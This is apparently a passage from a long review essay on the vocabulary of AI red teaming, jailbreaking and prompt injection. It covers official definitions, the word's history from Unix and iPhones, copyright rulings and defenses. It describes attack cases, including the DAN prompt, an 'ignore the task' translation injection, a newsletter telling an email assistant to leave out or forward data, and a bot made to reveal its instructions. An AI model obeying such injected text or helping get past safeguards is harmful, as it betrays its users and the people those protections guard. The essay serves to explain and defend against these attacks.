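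Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, found a different division among 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Depending on their academic background, some treated red teaming as exploration and others as classification, sorting prompts and replies into harmful and harmless. The second group's work is close to what Bullwinkel and colleagues call benchmarking, which they say is not red teaming. The term has no agreed definition, so neither group is misusing it. A prompt collection can only reveal the harms its makers thought to include, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the makers often overlook who the user is, the setting, and problems that build up over a long conversation.

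### Two criticisms of the new meaning

Majumdar and colleagues think that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and lost that element, which they consider the most valuable, when security specialists and then AI developers reduced it to a search for flaws. They want red teams to ask which of an organisation's own choices and oversights might make the system fail in actual use. A team that starts work after the model is finished is too late to find many of the answers.

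They therefore want red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who gains from the project and what the system must never do. During design, it would look at how people might come to rely too heavily on the system. Testing the model itself, which is most of what companies now call red teaming, would be a small part of the work. Lawyers, managers and experts on the system's subject would work alongside engineers.

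Ren and colleagues give the complaint about timing some support, since their participants mostly worked just before release. The historical argument is less convincing. Red teams that play an enemy are at least as old as red teams that question their own side's plans. AI developers took the term from computer security, where the questioning sense had never been the main one, so it is more accurate to say they never picked up that sense than that they lost it. Also, if a meeting of lawyers about an unbuilt product counts as red teaming, an outsider would learn even less from the phrase "we red-teamed it" than they do now. The questions Majumdar and colleagues want asked are good, but a company could ask them under another name.

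Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research but say they used no internal information, compare red-teaming with content moderation, which involves deciding which posts to remove from social media. Both deal with very similar harms, including hate speech, graphic violence, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Early moderators at some platforms used the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Platforms that relied on their own engineers tended to underestimate the harms that women and racial and sexual minorities faced. Platforms later passed much of the work to outside contractors, often abroad, and the public knew little about the rules or the people who applied them. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies starting to follow the same pattern, using employees first, then crowdworkers and vendors.

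When a security team copies a dummy payroll record, the test has clearly succeeded, but when a tester gets a chatbot to tell a cruel joke, someone has to decide whether the joke is harmful, and the answer depends on that person's values. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly find harmful content harder to assess than a security flaw, because harm is subjective and the same prompt may not produce the same reply again.

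The comparison is imperfect because moderators judge posts that real people have made, while red teamers provoke the material they judge. A moderator's queue therefore gives at least some idea of what users encounter, whereas a red teamer's collection of bad replies may include many that no ordinary user would ever see. The labor is closely similar, however. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may be unable to refuse the work and that confidentiality agreements may keep them from speaking about what they find. They add that using "red-teaming" as a verb makes it easier to forget that people do it.

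### Official definitions and what they exclude

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition added that such testing is "often" done in a controlled environment with the developers' help, and "most often" by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods, but it required none of these. Almost any organised search for flaws would have qualified, including a fixed set of questions about bias that a developer put to its own model. The definition would not have covered a user who came across a dangerous reply by accident. It would also have excluded document audits and meetings about whether to build a system, and therefore most of what Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming before development.

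The order required developers of models that posed serious risks to share the results of their red-team safety tests with the government, and a broad definition of red-teaming makes such a duty to disclose harder to avoid. But that breadth is a drawback when a company cites red-teaming as proof of care, because the weakest qualifying test gets the same label as the strongest. President Trump later revoked the order and, according to CSO Online, left standards largely to industry and voluntary frameworks.

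The European Union's AI Act (2024) instead requires "adversarial testing" from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Providers must carry out and document this testing to identify and reduce those risks. The Act does not define the phrase, but an annex gives red teaming as an example. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, also treats red teaming as one method of adversarial testing and lists benchmarks separately. This reverses industry usage, in which red teaming is the broader term and includes adversarial testing.

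A provider that ran only standard question sets would probably fall short of the European duty, although it could have claimed to meet the American definition. A provider that attacked its model but kept no record would also fall short, as would one that tested only for rude replies, because rudeness is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. It is unclear how hard the tester must try. If one employee attacks the model for an afternoon, that is adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, and a regulator who thought it inadequate would have to rely on the Act's other requirements, such as following the state of the art.

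NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI calls red-teaming an evolving practice. It describes exercises that look for adverse behavior and stress safeguards, and says the testers can be members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI systems. An exercise run by non-experts therefore still counts as red-teaming as long as they try to find adverse behavior, though NIST warns that testers' backgrounds affect the quality of the results.

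The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, has used more specific names for some of its tests. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported on jailbreaking separately from "agent hijacking", in which hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads divert it from the user's task. A malicious instruction typed by the user would not count as agent hijacking.

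### What remains of the security sense

Security specialists expect a red team to imitate a specific adversary. Microsoft had a good reason to relax this expectation, because an AI system can do harm even when nobody attacks it, and a team that only imitated attackers would miss such failures. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it than when someone worked to extract it.

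This is a reason for testers to imitate ordinary users as well, but not to stop imitating specific kinds of people. Testers told only to find harmful behavior tend to find the easiest kind, as the crowdworkers did, and their results don't show who might cause or suffer the harm. Microsoft's framework requires testers to say whether they are playing a scammer or a distressed user, which keeps the old requirement to imitate someone specific without assuming that person is an enemy.

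Many AI developers have also narrowed the target of red teaming from an organisation to a model. This is partly unavoidable for a company about to release a model that thousands of other businesses will build into their products, since most of those products do not exist yet. Microsoft's 2023 post distinguishes tests of a base model from tests of a finished application and describes both as useful. Once the application is finished, that reason for testing only the model no longer applies. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, compares the model to an engine and tells clients to "red team the entire car". Testing only the model would have missed the outdated video component in Microsoft's case study, which was not part of any AI model. A company that tested only the model can fairly say so, but if it says it red-teamed "the system", customers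 will assume it tested more than the model.

In a security exercise, most of the defenders do not know about the test, so the client learns whether anyone notices the intruder. Tests of a chatbot's refusals or classifiers do not need this secrecy because these safeguards act automatically, so developers lose little by helping the testers and may save time. But a company that runs a chatbot may also employ people who look for abuse and suspend accounts. If these people know about an exercise, it cannot show how quickly they would spot a real attacker. Secrecy would still be useful for testing them, but AI practice has dropped it, and none of the official definitions requires it.

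Only some AI red teams are still independent of the people whose work they test. Ray reports that Microsoft keeps its AI red team separate from the people who build the products, and the team passes its findings to another group that measures how serious the problems are. Many of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had no such separation. A small company may be unable to afford a separate team, but it could at least disclose that the same people attacked and repaired the system.

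The case for changing red teaming is weakest when it comes to handling the findings. With language models, it is just as important that a report reach someone with the power and the duty to act on it. Repairs can be harder because developers cannot simply correct a faulty line in a trained model, so more follow-up is needed. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had responded little in public to published research on jailbreaks, and that most of the weaknesses persisted even when researchers had told the companies about them. They describe one exception, in which Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and informed OpenAI. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and banned it in its terms of use, but only after the researchers had published their paper, 90 days after first warning the company.

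## Jailbreaking, from locked phones to chatbots

Feffer and colleagues complained that jailbreaks were fixed slowly. Chatbot users took the word "jailbreak" from iPhone owners, who may have taken it from Unix, a family of operating systems that dates from about 1970.

### Jails for programs and phones

Files on a Unix system sit in a tree of folders under a single top folder. In 1979 the developers of Unix added a command, chroot, that gives a program a different top folder. The program cannot name files outside that folder, so it normally cannot open them. Programmers came to call this arrangement a "chroot jail". FreeBSD, a later system in the Unix family, extended the idea in 1999 with a feature named "jail", which divides one computer into several small systems that share the same core software. A small hosting company had wanted such a feature to keep its own services separate from its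 customers'. A program that breaks out of a jail gains powers that the computer's administrator never gave it.

In July 2007, soon after the first iPhone went on sale, developers released a tool that removed Apple's restrictions on the phone, a process called jailbreaking. A game that ran only on jailbroken phones soon followed. Apple opened its App Store a year later but decided which programs could appear there. It once rejected an app by a Pulitzer-winning cartoonist for ridiculing public figures. Some owners kept jailbreaking their phones to customize the phones' appearance, type Chinese more easily or run programs Apple had rejected, and others wanted pirated software. Apple later added many features that jailbreakers already had, including Control Center and interactive widgets.

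### The copyright exemption for phones

Jailbreaking a phone could be illegal in the United States even for its owner. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as a phone's firmware. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

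The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) describes a request by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, for an exemption that would cover phone jailbreaking. Apple confirmed that the iPhone's firmware had to validate every program, and argued that altering the firmware infringed its copyright. The Register of Copyrights agreed that the checks controlled access to a copyrighted work, so the prohibition applied. But she thought the alteration was fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission, because people were modifying their own devices for private purposes and a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 of the firmware's more than 8 million bytes. Apple also feared for its reputation and the integrity of the iPhone's "ecosystem", but the Register considered these a phone maker's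 concerns rather than a copyright owner's.

The exemption covered jailbreaking only to run lawfully obtained programs. It did not allow anyone to sell jailbreaking as a service, and EFF warned owners that Apple could still hinder them through technical measures and contracts. The 2012 rule allowed people to jailbreak phones but not tablets, as the law firm Sunstein explained in *You Can Jailbreak Phones But Not Tablets*. In 2015 the Librarian added tablets and smart televisions, according to iClarified's *Library of Congress Rules Jailbreaking Your Smartphone, Tablet and Smart TV* (2015), but TMCA's *New Exemptions to the DMCA* lists dedicated e-book readers and game consoles among the rejected requests.

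### The word reaches chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* reported that users had found several ways past its safeguards by the end of the day. The best-known early jailbreak, a prompt called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", appeared that December, according to Newsio's *ChatGPT's jailbreak tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023). The press soon adopted the users' term, as in Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*.

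These users meant roughly what iPhone owners had meant by jailbreaking, which was freeing a product that could do more than its maker allowed. The prompts give some evidence of this. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the keywords in jailbreak prompts with those in other prompts. Both kinds mentioned ChatGPT, but jailbreak prompts tended to name OpenAI as well, perhaps because their writers were arguing with the company's policy.

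Researchers took up the word "jailbreak" in 2023. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha et al., 2023) traces it from blogs to Reddit and then to academic papers. The paper uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, although many security specialists now separate the two. In research papers, "jailbreak" usually has the developer's sense of an attack on a safeguard.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine both senses in *Don't Listen To Me*, writing that jailbreakers aim "to unlock or misuse the full potential" of a model. A user who gets a chatbot to swear has unlocked something and may be delighted. The developer may not care about the swearing but wants to know whether a safeguard failed and whether anyone could get hurt.

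### A request on behalf of AI researchers

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption of their own. The original petition concerned research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including HackerOne, widened it to "trustworthiness" research, which covers harmful and discriminatory outputs more generally. They said researchers avoided such work for fear of losing their accounts or being sued.

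The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed the advice. The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but objected that Section 1201 did not seem to prohibit it in the first place. The law protects measures that require a user to supply something, such as a password, to gain access. A chatbot's safeguards work differently, because an almost endless variety of prompts will get through them. The Office granted that a jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt, so it does not appear to remove or disable anything. The Office called such prompts "not analogous" to jailbreaking devices.

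An exemption would not have solved the researchers' main problem, because a company that dislikes a test could still close the tester's account. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision was not a judgement on it (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

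Phone owners therefore won an exemption because the law applied to them, while AI researchers were denied one largely because the law probably did not cover their work. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, indicates that some of the researchers' allies were fairly pleased. But the decision offers limited reassurance, because the Office repeatedly described the evidence before it as thin, considered only services that companies host online, and said nothing to protect researchers who break a company's terms of service.

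### Phones and models compared

The Copyright Office compared the two kinds of jailbreak for a legal purpose. They also differ in ways that affect what readers should infer from the term.

iPhone users own their phones, although in 2010 the U.S. Copyright Office could not decide whether they also owned their copy of the firmware. Most chatbot users send text to a company's computers and own neither those computers nor the model. They are closer to the program in a Unix jail, which runs on someone else's computer. The argument that people may do what they like with their own property therefore supports phone jailbreaking but gives little support to jailbreaking a hosted chatbot.

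The iPhone's firmware checks whether Apple has approved a program, which is a question with a definite answer. A chatbot's safeguards are supposed to block harmful help, but people disagree about what counts as harmful. Jailbreaking a phone also alters the software that enforces the restriction, whereas a jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model or its classifiers.

Phone and chatbot jailbreaks differ in how long they last. Some phone jailbreaks survive a restart, while others require the owner to run a tool again after each one. A jailbreak prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. The user can send it again in a new conversation, but it may not work, and other users still face the ordinary safeguards.

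A successful phone jailbreak usually lets the owner install any program that will run on the phone. Success with a model comes in degrees, and a model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer. Yu and colleagues had people judge both whether a model gave a harmful reply and how detailed the reply was. Under the grading instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), graders give partial credit for useful information that does not fully answer the request, and they look for subtle factual errors.

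People who jailbreak their phones take on much of the risk themselves, because a jailbroken phone is easier to infect with malware and may miss security updates. Developers can lose money to piracy, and Apple worried about its reputation. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the person most at risk may have no part in the conversation, such as someone who later receives a fraudulent message the model helped write. Often nobody is at risk, as when the model tells a rude joke.

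Fixing flaws in a phone's software can stop a particular jailbreak, but other flaws may remain. In February 2013 a group of developers released evasi0n, an iPhone jailbreak that relied on six flaws. People downloaded more than seven million copies in four days. Six weeks later Apple released an update that fixed four of the flaws, and the jailbreak no longer worked on updated phones. That December the group released a new version for the iPhone's next major operating system.

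The company behind a chatbot can change it for every user at once, but it has more trouble fixing the weakness that a jailbreak exploits. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tried to stop three small models from ever writing the word "purple". After training with the better of two methods, the models avoided the word on every ordinary test question, but an automated attack got them to write it at least 96% of the time. After further training on examples of the attack, the models resisted new examples every time. But when the researchers ran the attack afresh against the retrained models, it got them to write the word more than 91% of the time.

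The experiment shows that success against known examples of an attack is poor evidence of success against the next version. It does not show that repairs to commercial chatbots are worthless, because the attacker had full access to the models' weights, which users of a commercial chatbot lack, and each round of training made the attack slower to carry out. A program can easily check whether a reply contains "purple", so, as Kim and colleagues point out, a filter on the output would have solved their problem completely, but no such check exists for whether a reply is harmful.

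### What counts as a jailbreak

Published definitions disagree about whether a jailbreak requires bad intent, a broken rule, a harmful result or some combination of these.

Rao and colleagues define jailbreaking as giving a model "malicious text" to make it depart from its developers' intentions. In their example, a developer sets up a model to translate English into Spanish, a user asks for Hindi, and the model supplies it. They count the model as jailbroken, even though a Hindi translation would harm nobody. "Malicious" here seems to mean only that the user wanted something the developer did not.

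Yu and colleagues also make intent central, but the user need only intend to bypass "ethical, legal, or any other forms of constraints" that the developer has imposed. To measure harm, they needed a more specific standard. They found no universal one, so they used OpenAI's content policy. When a company rewrites such a policy, it also changes which replies count as harmful.

Other definitions depend more on the reply. In *CCFC* (2025), which proposes a method of blocking jailbreaks, an attack succeeds if the reply contains anything that violates policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, sets a stricter test. An attacker turns a harmful request into a different prompt, and a judge decides whether the model's reply fulfils the malicious intent of the original request. The judge uses the original because the altered prompt may look nothing like it. If a model asked for a convincing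 fraudulent email replies only with insults, and the policy prohibits insults, the attack succeeds by the *CCFC* test but fails by the *SoK* test.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) counts something as a jailbreak only if someone bypasses the safeguards and the model produces "unsafe or unintended outputs". Because of the word "unintended", this definition also covers the Hindi greeting. The paper includes attacks that change the model's weights as well as attacks that use prompts.

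*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024) counts a model as jailbroken only if it at least partly understood the request and then gave an unsafe answer. In a trial of three jailbreaks translated into Tamil, a Llama 2 model understood none of them, so the researchers marked the test as not applicable instead of recording three refusals.

The paper also offers a proof that some models can have no reliable jailbreak detector, but the proof has a gap. It starts with the most powerful model that anyone can jailbreak, adds a detector, and finds a contradiction because the combined system is more powerful. But nobody could jailbreak the combined system if the detector were perfect, so there would be no contradiction. The paper does support the more modest claim that a detector satisfying one company's definition of harm will make mistakes by another's.

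### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers use "universal jailbreak" more narrowly than its literal meaning of a jailbreak that always works everywhere, and they differ on what such a jailbreak has to work across.

One jailbreak can work across many requests. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes a piece of text that an attacker can add to any harmful question the model would normally refuse. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares such jailbreaks to "master keys", which an attacker can reuse with little adaptation instead of working out a new approach for each question.

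A jailbreak may also work across kinds of harm, such as fraud and weapons, but one labeled "universal" does not always do so. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds in more than 75% of attempts in at least one of the areas of misuse tested. A jailbreak that worked 80% of the time in one area and never in the others would therefore qualify. The researchers report separately how many areas each jailbreak covers. They found no universal jailbreak for the most recent Claude and GPT models, though less reliable ones may exist.

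Finally, a jailbreak may work on more than one model. Researchers usually call this "transferability", which *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines as the ability of a prompt developed against one model to draw harmful behavior from another. An attacker could therefore prepare a jailbreak on a freely available model and then use it on a commercial one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that jailbreaks transfer only sometimes, and are more likely to when they are strong against the original model and when the two models represent text internally in similar ways.

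*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes transfer, where a jailbreak prompt works on different models, from universality, where it works for different harmful requests. A prompt can have one property without the other, so a report of a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret unless it names the requests, the kinds of harm and the models that the researchers tried.

### Four hard cases

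The table applies three simple tests, each based on one element of the published definitions, to cases where people might disagree.

| Case | Bad intent required | Breach of policy required | Harmful result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist gets a violent scene after a refusal | No | Only if the policy prohibits the scene | Probably not |
| A user gets past a safeguard by accident | No | Yes, if the reply breaks the policy | Only if the reply is harmful |
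| A user overcomes a refusal and learns public facts | Depends on the user's purpose | Only if the policy prohibits the answer | Usually not |
| An owner retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing | Depends on the owner's purpose | Unclear whose policy applies | Depends on what the model then produces |

The novelist's case depends on what the developer was trying to prevent. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a project in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence, but clever prompt writers could always get around the training. Any violent scene counted as a failure, however good the story, because the researchers wanted to see whether they could enforce a rule at all. A commercial chatbot's policy may allow violence in fiction. If so, the refusal was a mistake, and the novelist corrected it by rephrasing the request.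 Yet someone who saw only the refusal and the later scene could easily call the rephrasing a jailbreak.

For Yu and colleagues, a jailbreak requires an intention to get around the developer's constraints, so an accidental bypass does not count. The *CCFC* test is based only on the reply, so it would give an accident and an attack the same score. It seems clearer to call the accident a safeguard failure and keep "jailbreak" for deliberate attempts. The developer should still record the accident, because an attacker may be able to get the same reply on purpose.

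A claim to have jailbroken a chatbot can be true but unimpressive if the chatbot revealed only public facts. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how a well-known poison affects the body, and a user rewords the question until the chatbot gives the account found in any encyclopedia. Yu and colleagues would count this as a jailbreak because the user meant to get past a restriction and did so. Under the StrongREJECT grading instructions, however, graders should not reward a reply whose only helpful content is general, harmless information about the topic.

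The AI practice that most resembles jailbreaking a phone is retraining an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The owner alters their own copy of the software, and the change affects every later conversation. The definitions in *SoK* and in Rao and colleagues' 2023 paper leave this out because they cover only attacks made through text. Peláez-González and colleagues include changes to a model's weights, so their definition could cover it. Even here, intent can be hard to establish. The Copyright Office cited a study in which retraining a model for innocent purposes weakened its safeguards, so an owner who only wanted a better customer-service assistant could end up with a partly jailbroken one.

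## Prompt injection, vulnerability and patch

Many security specialists would call Rao and colleagues' Hindi translation a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. The term "prompt injection" also began with a translation trick. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, posted examples of prompts that told GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 did.

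### A name taken from databases

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name a day later. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he called Goodside's trick a security exploit and compared it to SQL injection. The AI security company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection", according to a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted by PrivacyTools. Preamble did not publicise its finding at first, according to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, and Willison's term stayed in use.

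Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a "name" box on a website. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it as part of the command and expose or delete records. Developers were building software on GPT-3 in the same way. Their programs attached the user's text to an instruction the developers had written, and the model received both as one string. In a March 2024 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison made this joining of trusted and untrusted text the test for whether an attack is prompt injection.

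### An email addressed to the assistant

Suppose Marta asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is a gardening club's newsletter, which includes an instruction for AI assistants to mention the club's plant sale first. The program combines the developer's instructions, Marta's request and all the messages into one text, which the model then continues. The injection has worked if the summary opens with the plant sale and puts her manager's message about a cancelled meeting last.

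Because the club never had access to Marta's assistant, security specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection, a term Learn Prompting credits to researcher Kai Greshake in 2023. Here it produced only an odd summary, but the possible damage grows with what the assistant can do. If the assistant can also search Marta's mail and send messages, a malicious newsletter could include instructions to forward her company's sales figures to a stranger.

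An injection can happen by accident. Willison describes a question-answering tool that searched his own software's documentation. When someone asked about the meaning of life, the tool retrieved a passage containing a sample instruction to play a witty gerbil, and the model answered as a gerbil.

### Whose rule is broken

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's policy to get a reply they want, whereas in Marta's case a third party works against the user. Following the newsletter's request would break no content policy, only the rule that Marta's assistant should take instructions from Marta.

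This difference in victims does not always match Willison's test. Days after he coined the term, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. People got it to reveal its instructions and to make absurd threats against the US president. This was prompt injection by Willison's definition, because the bot had joined their text to the company's. But the bot was answering the same people who wrote the malicious text, and the victim was the company, as in many jailbreaks. The Hindi translation is a similar case. Specialists often call such cases *direct* injection, and prompt injection and jailbreaking are hardest to tell apart in them.

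Others besides Rao and colleagues have treated prompt injection and jailbreaking as one. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a discussion with Willison and others changed his mind. He had been working on a paper about HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, and could find no agreed definitions. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* reports that the 2025 list of top risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, still groups the two. Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, instead describes jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as one means of reaching it.

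Willison objects to merging "prompt injection" with "jailbreaking" mainly because it leads people to buy the wrong protection. A filter trained on jailbreaks is built to detect requests that a model should refuse. But a request to forward the latest sales figures is ordinary when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger, so a filter that examines only the wording has little basis for telling them apart. Willison also complains that people who dislike refusals dismiss injection defenses as censorship, although someone who wants a model with no content restrictions still needs an assistant that ignores instructions from strangers.

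His claim that injection is far more serious than jailbreaking is now weaker, though the distinction between the two is unaffected. In 2024 he wrote that jailbreaks mostly led to embarrassing screenshots, and that he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

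Willison accepts that the categories overlap. Developers often put some of a chatbot's restrictions in its hidden instructions, so an injection that overrides those instructions can also be a jailbreak. Learn Prompting tries to remove the overlap by limiting the term "jailbreak" to attacks on models without developer instructions. That would exclude most jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, which normally run with such instructions. It is easier to count such an attack as both, and to say who wrote the text and who was harmed.

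### Where the SQL analogy fails

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text purely as a value, whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model that would likewise accept instructions and data through separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate inputs but still followed instructions placed in the data. By April 2023 Willison thought this separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the kinds of model then in use.

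In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a fuller argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director whom it names only as David C. He had noticed that experienced web security specialists misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it resembled SQL injection. Engineers can enforce a separation between commands and data in a database because it processes them differently, but a language model handles everything in its prompt the same way, as text to continue. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from certain sources, or mark which passages are data, but the model still does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

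Developers insert markers into a chat model's input to show whether a passage comes from the developer, the user or the model. These markers give the model some information, but they do not constrain it as a placeholder constrains a database. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested how well models follow the markers. According to Willison's summary, models relied heavily on a passage's style to identify its source. Rewriting the attack text so that it no longer resembled the expected style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen little change in meaning.

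David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage instead. He endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The gardening club cannot send mail from Marta's account, so her assistant should not be able to either while it reads the club's newsletter. The trade site Security Boulevard agreed in *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) and advised developers to put conventional access controls around the model.

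Test results from newer models are the most serious challenge to the NCSC's pessimism. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* (2026), Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios of indirect injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and two other Claude models running in "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. In a separate public challenge, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running an older Claude model, and none extracted its secrets.

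These results suggest that injection has become much harder, which matters when deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but they do not establish the kind of boundary a database has. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. A reader objected that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had not followed a hidden instruction but had run a harmful file without recognising it. Willison agreed. Under this narrower definition, Rehberger's attack does not change the count of 720 failures, but it would still have compromised the user's computer.

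The SQL comparison is more accurate as history. Security specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, and David C says attacks peaked around 2010, because many websites had not adopted the available protections. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software. This time, companies would have no complete remedy to adopt afterwards.

### Is an unwanted reply a vulnerability?

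Programmers call almost any unintended software behavior a bug. A vulnerability usually means that a program violates its specification or security rules. A reported vulnerability can receive a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10.

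Prompt injection in a finished product can fit this scheme quite well. In 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its office assistant that let an outsider extract a company's data through injected instructions, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The attack broke a clear rule of the product, that outsiders must not read internal files.

The term "vulnerability" fits a jailbreak less well. The developer may have a detailed policy on what the model should refuse, but the model does not follow it line by line as a specification. One unwanted reply is a little like one faulty item from a factory with a known defect rate. A prompt that reliably produces such replies on many subjects is closer to what a security engineer means by a vulnerability.

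OpenAI (2026) addresses this element of chance in the rules for its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of safety problems. The programme accepts third-party prompt injections only if they work at least 50% of the time. A threshold helps staff confirm a report, but it is a poor guide to danger. An injected email that works one time in three falls below the threshold, yet an attacker who sends three has a 1 − (2/3)³, or roughly 70%, chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

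Jailbreaks do not usually have catalogue numbers. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, there is no established process comparable to CVE tracking for disclosing claims that someone has bypassed an AI model's safeguards. As a result, two people arguing about "the Fable jailbreak" may have different prompts in mind.

CVSS is even harder to apply. Its base score depends on harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, and is zero when an attack affects none of them. Jailbreaking a chatbot for advice on fraud typically exposes no stored data, alters no records and interrupts no service. Any harm falls on a person outside the system. Anthropic and several partners have therefore drafted a separate severity scale for jailbreaks that concern cyberattacks.

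OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties by using the word "bug". Its safety programme explicitly accepts reports of problems that would not qualify as security vulnerabilities, if the reports describe a plausible route to real harm.

### What "patched" can mean

Willison said in 2023 that in twenty years of security-related programming he had been used to finding a vulnerability, working out the fix, applying it and telling everyone. Companies still announce that they have "patched" a jailbreak or an injection, but these fixes vary widely in how well they work.

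A company can block the exact wording that someone reported and then truthfully say that the prompt no longer works, even if a paraphrase still does. David C warns against relying on blocking specific wordings, since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

Retraining a model or classifier on examples of the attack should cover more variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In Kim and colleagues' "purple" experiment, however, retraining did not stop a fresh run of the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whose 14 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found much the same for 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and injections. Attack success rates for most of these defenses were originally reported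 as near zero. According to Willison's summary, attackers who could adapt their attempts to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

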